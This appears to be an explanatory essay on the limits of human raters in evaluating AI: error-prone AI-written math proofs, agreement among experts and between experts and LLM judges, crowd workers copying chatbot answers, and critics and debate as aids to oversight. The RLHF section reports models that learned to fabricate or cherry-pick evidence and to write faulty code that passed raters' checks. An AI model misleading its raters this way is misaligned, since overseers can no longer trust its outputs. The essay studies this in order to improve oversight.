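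Within a day, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, because one of the three had a sign error and the other two relied on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The withdrawals reflect only the errors that somebody has found, so three out of 722 is not an error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

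Evaluating the model takes much less reading than checking every result. Suppose mathematicians read a random sample of 50 results without formal proofs and 45 hold up. The evaluator could estimate that 90% of such results are correct, with a margin of error from about 78% to 97%. At 80 hours per result, the reading would take 4,000 hours, which is a lot but not impossible.

But the sample would only describe what OpenAI chose to publish. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the ones the model failed to solve. If the model wrote many false solutions that OpenAI discarded, the published manuscripts would make it look more reliable than it is.

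### What a formal proof leaves for people to do

AI systems are quickly getting better at turning ordinary proofs into Lean. Quanta Magazine reports that a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

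Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the most extreme case. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, and they will need much longer than the proof checkers did, even though the draft is far shorter.

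People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should and decide whether the result is new and important. Correct Lean code also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in the paper. Hansen believes the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. The mismatch hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the model can solve the problem, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to know whether the model can explain its solution.

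Without a Lean version, a few people have to check the proof themselves. OpenAI says its model has proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. Five physicists are vetting the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced it is correct before they release it.

### Answers that convince without being correct

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, so raters have to judge it by reading, and training can teach a model to exploit this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that raters approve of. Raters in the study had three to ten minutes to judge either a computer program or an answer to a question about a long text.

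After the training, raters approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tried.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and far from superhuman. The raters were at a disadvantage mainly because they had so little time. A shortage of rater hours can therefore also make ratings less accurate, since a rater who could find an error in an hour may miss it in ten minutes. The experiment is weak evidence of how often today's models mislead raters, but training any model on human approval creates the same incentive.

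Models have also become much more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. These results may not carry over to grading, because a rater looking for errors may be harder to win over than someone deciding whether to donate, and a persuasive argument can also be true. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether raters accept wrong answers more often when a model tries to persuade them than when the same answers are worded plainly. Until then, the finding is a reason for caution with ratings that depend on how convincing an answer sounds.

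### How much expert raters agree

When open-ended work has no ground truth, researchers can't measure a rater's accuracy directly, so they measure how often raters agree. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering design. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%.

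The grader looks almost as good as an expert, but agreement understates the difference. Suppose that one of the two pieces of work really is better, and that two graders identify it with probabilities p and q. If their errors are independent, the arithmetic of the coin example gives the probability that they agree:

agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two equally good experts agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so a 5-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about 7 points in accuracy. Experts who share some mistakes are less accurate than this calculation suggests. If experts disagree because they value different things, there is no single right answer to measure them against.

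Under the same assumptions, a majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Evaluators should therefore use several raters per answer when they need to trust each verdict, for instance to correct an LLM judge. If they only want to rank models, they do better with one rater per answer and more questions. For the same number of ratings, this averages out the raters' errors just as well and makes the ranking depend less on which questions are in the test.

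The best model in the original GDPval study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% in *Introducing GPT-5.2*. If graders usually rate the model's work at least as highly as a professional's, they are increasingly judging work better than they or their colleagues would produce. Agreement among graders doesn't show whether they can still find the mistakes in that work.

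### Experts against a model judge

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping human experts. They recruited 47 people with experience in European business, who wrote 413 tasks based on situations from their own work. Each task's writer also made a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover. Two experts independently graded six models' answers to each task. This took each expert about five hours per task, or more than 4,000 hours in total.

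A model solved a task if its answer met at least 60% of the checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general qualities such as reasoning. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9% of the tasks. The authors also wrote answers to 33 of the tasks, and other experts graded these without knowing who had written them. The human answers solved 92.4% of the tasks and came first in 74% of the rankings.

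Two features of the study favour the human answers. The person who wrote each answer had also written the checklist, so the answer covered most of the points. These writers also had to revise their tasks or checklists, about 30 times on average, until a language model met no more than 60% of the checklist. The rankings are better evidence because they didn't depend directly on the checklist.

This shows that experts can write better answers than these models. To test whether experts are also better judges, Arnal and colleagues had one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade the same answers. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.34 means that two rankings agree on the order of 67% of pairs.

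| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts, by preference | 0.34 | 67% |
| Two experts, by checklist | 0.43 | about 72% |
| LLM judge and one expert, by preference | 0.47 | about 74% |
| LLM judge and one expert, by checklist | 0.51 | about 76% |
| LLM judge and the experts' average, by preference | 0.54 | 77% |

The LLM judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. It also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts. Arnal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human evaluation is unmatched. They argue that the judge exaggerates the differences between models, and that this explains its higher agreement.

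The judge exaggerates the differences between models, with average ratings for the best and worst 1.8 points apart, compared with 1.1 for the experts. But τ depends only on the order of the answers, so exaggeration can raise it only by breaking ties. A simpler explanation is that two experts often disagree on a single task, while the judge's ratings are closer to what experts think on average. The study therefore doesn't show that experts rank models better than an LLM judge does.

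A better reason not to rely on the judge for absolute scores is that it credited every model with a smaller share of the checklist than the experts did, by 1 to 11 percentage points. With a pass mark of 60%, such differences can decide whether an answer passes. This is only one judge, as Arnal and colleagues acknowledge, and others may be stricter or more lenient.

Arnal and colleagues also found, by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from their data, that 150 tasks would have been enough to rank the six models. That would have taken about 1,500 hours of experts' time. Adding a new model later is harder, because the original experts may no longer be available and different ones would apply different standards.

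### Raters who let a model do the work

Some ratings collected from crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, actually come from chatbots, because workers can paste in a question and submit the chatbot's answer as their own. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* that about 30% of workers on a summarising task used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this share by about half. The estimate is old and may not apply to rating, which takes less writing than summarising.

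When raters copy their answers from an LLM, the evaluator pays human wages for an LLM judge without knowing which one. The usual quality check, agreement between raters, makes things worse because workers who copy from the same model agree almost perfectly and so look like the best raters.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, use peer prediction to find crowd workers who use language models to answer. The evaluator gets labels for the same items from a language model, then scores how much two workers' answers have in common beyond what the model's labels explain. The method needs no training data and works for tasks such as multiple-choice labelling, where there is no text to check for signs of AI writing. Zhang and colleagues prove that it works under certain conditions and report that it reliably detected low-effort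 cheating in real crowdsourcing data.

In the coin example, two careful workers each see the correct side 80% of the time, and two cheats copy a language model's answer. All errors are independent, except that the cheats repeat the model's. The table shows the mutual information, in nats, between the answers within each pair, first on its own and then given the model's label.

| | Model's label unknown | Known, model right 80% of the time | Known, model right 99% of the time |
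|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful workers | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.0002 |
| Two workers who copy the model | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary peer prediction would reward workers who copy a model's labels, just as it rewards students who grade essays by their length. If the evaluator knows the model's labels and rewards only what answers add to them, the copiers earn zero. But if the model is right 99% of the time, careful workers also earn almost nothing, because their answers can add very little. The method can therefore tell honest workers from copiers only while people know something the model doesn't. The copiers' shared mistakes may also pass for independent knowledge if the evaluator's labels come from a different model than the one they copied.

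### Questions that only people can answer

Some evaluations measure what people want. If a developer wants to know which of two tones users prefer in a chat assistant, the users' opinion is the ground truth. A model may learn to predict that opinion, but it can't be more accurate than the users themselves. Chatbot Arena collects ratings of this kind for free from people who want to use the models anyway.

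When an evaluation measures preferences, the difficulty is choosing whom to ask. Arena ranked Grok-4 near the top overall but last among voters in Afro-Asiatic languages, and both rankings were right for the groups they covered. A developer couldn't learn what other groups prefer by collecting more votes from the same visitors. Preferences can also depend on false beliefs, as when a user prefers an economics report with a mistake about interest rates because it reads well. The user can judge how pleasant the report is to read, but someone else has to check whether it is true.

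How cautious a model should be with medical advice is partly a factual question about what harm the advice causes, and partly a question of value about how much risk people should be free to take. A model can help with the facts, but the choice about risk still belongs to people, even as models improve.

### Help from critics and debate

Raters may be able to keep up with stronger models if other models help them. The simplest helper is a critic, which reads an answer and lists possible errors for the rater to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that critics trained by OpenAI caught more errors in computer code than paid human reviewers. The critics also reported errors that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic did this less often than the critic alone.

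In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. People chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The set-up made this gain easier to achieve, because one debater always defended the correct answer and a program marked which quotations really came from the story. When a new model solves a problem that no other model can, there may be no opponent able to explain why a wrong answer is wrong.

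Debate helps less on real controversies. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to assess factual claims about COVID-19. Their judgments were about 10% more accurate with a debate between two AI advisers than with advice from one.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) studied people who checked facts in AI-written text. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They used its help more sensibly when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI's rating where it was confident and a person's where it wasn't gave better results than using either alone. It also saves human hours for the cases where the AI is unsure.

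### When raters are the limit

Whether human raters limit an evaluation depends first on whether anyone can check the outcome. A solution to an equation can be checked by substituting it back in, and Lean can check a finished proof, so neither needs a rater. The outcome of a business plan is harder to use because it may take a year to appear and depend on much besides the plan, so someone has to judge the plan by reading it.

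Whether human raters become the bottleneck also depends on how long a competent judgment takes. A developer can hire enough people to judge a sample of 1,000 answers at ten minutes each. But when a judgment takes 80 hours and only a few dozen people in the world are qualified to make it, as with some of OpenAI's manuscripts, even a sample of 50 could occupy all of them for weeks. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that setting a shorter time limit would only hide the problem.

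AI assistance can relieve either shortage, but only if it makes raters more accurate rather than more confident. An evaluator can test this with answers whose correctness is already known. Suppose raters judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, once without help and once with each of two assistants:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 85 | 40 | 72.5% |
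| Assistant A | 95 | 50 | 72.5% |
| Assistant B | 90 | 15 | 87.5% |

Assistant A makes raters accept more answers, both right and wrong. They may feel more confident and agree with each other more often, but they are no more accurate than before, and they now accept half of the wrong answers. Only assistant B extends what raters can judge. An evaluator who looked only at confidence or agreement could easily choose assistant A.

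The wrong answers in such a test should come from the new model or from a model trained to be convincing, because obvious mistakes would make any assistant look useful. The evaluator also has to repeat the test for each stronger model, since an assistant that exposes one model's errors may miss or even defend those of the next.
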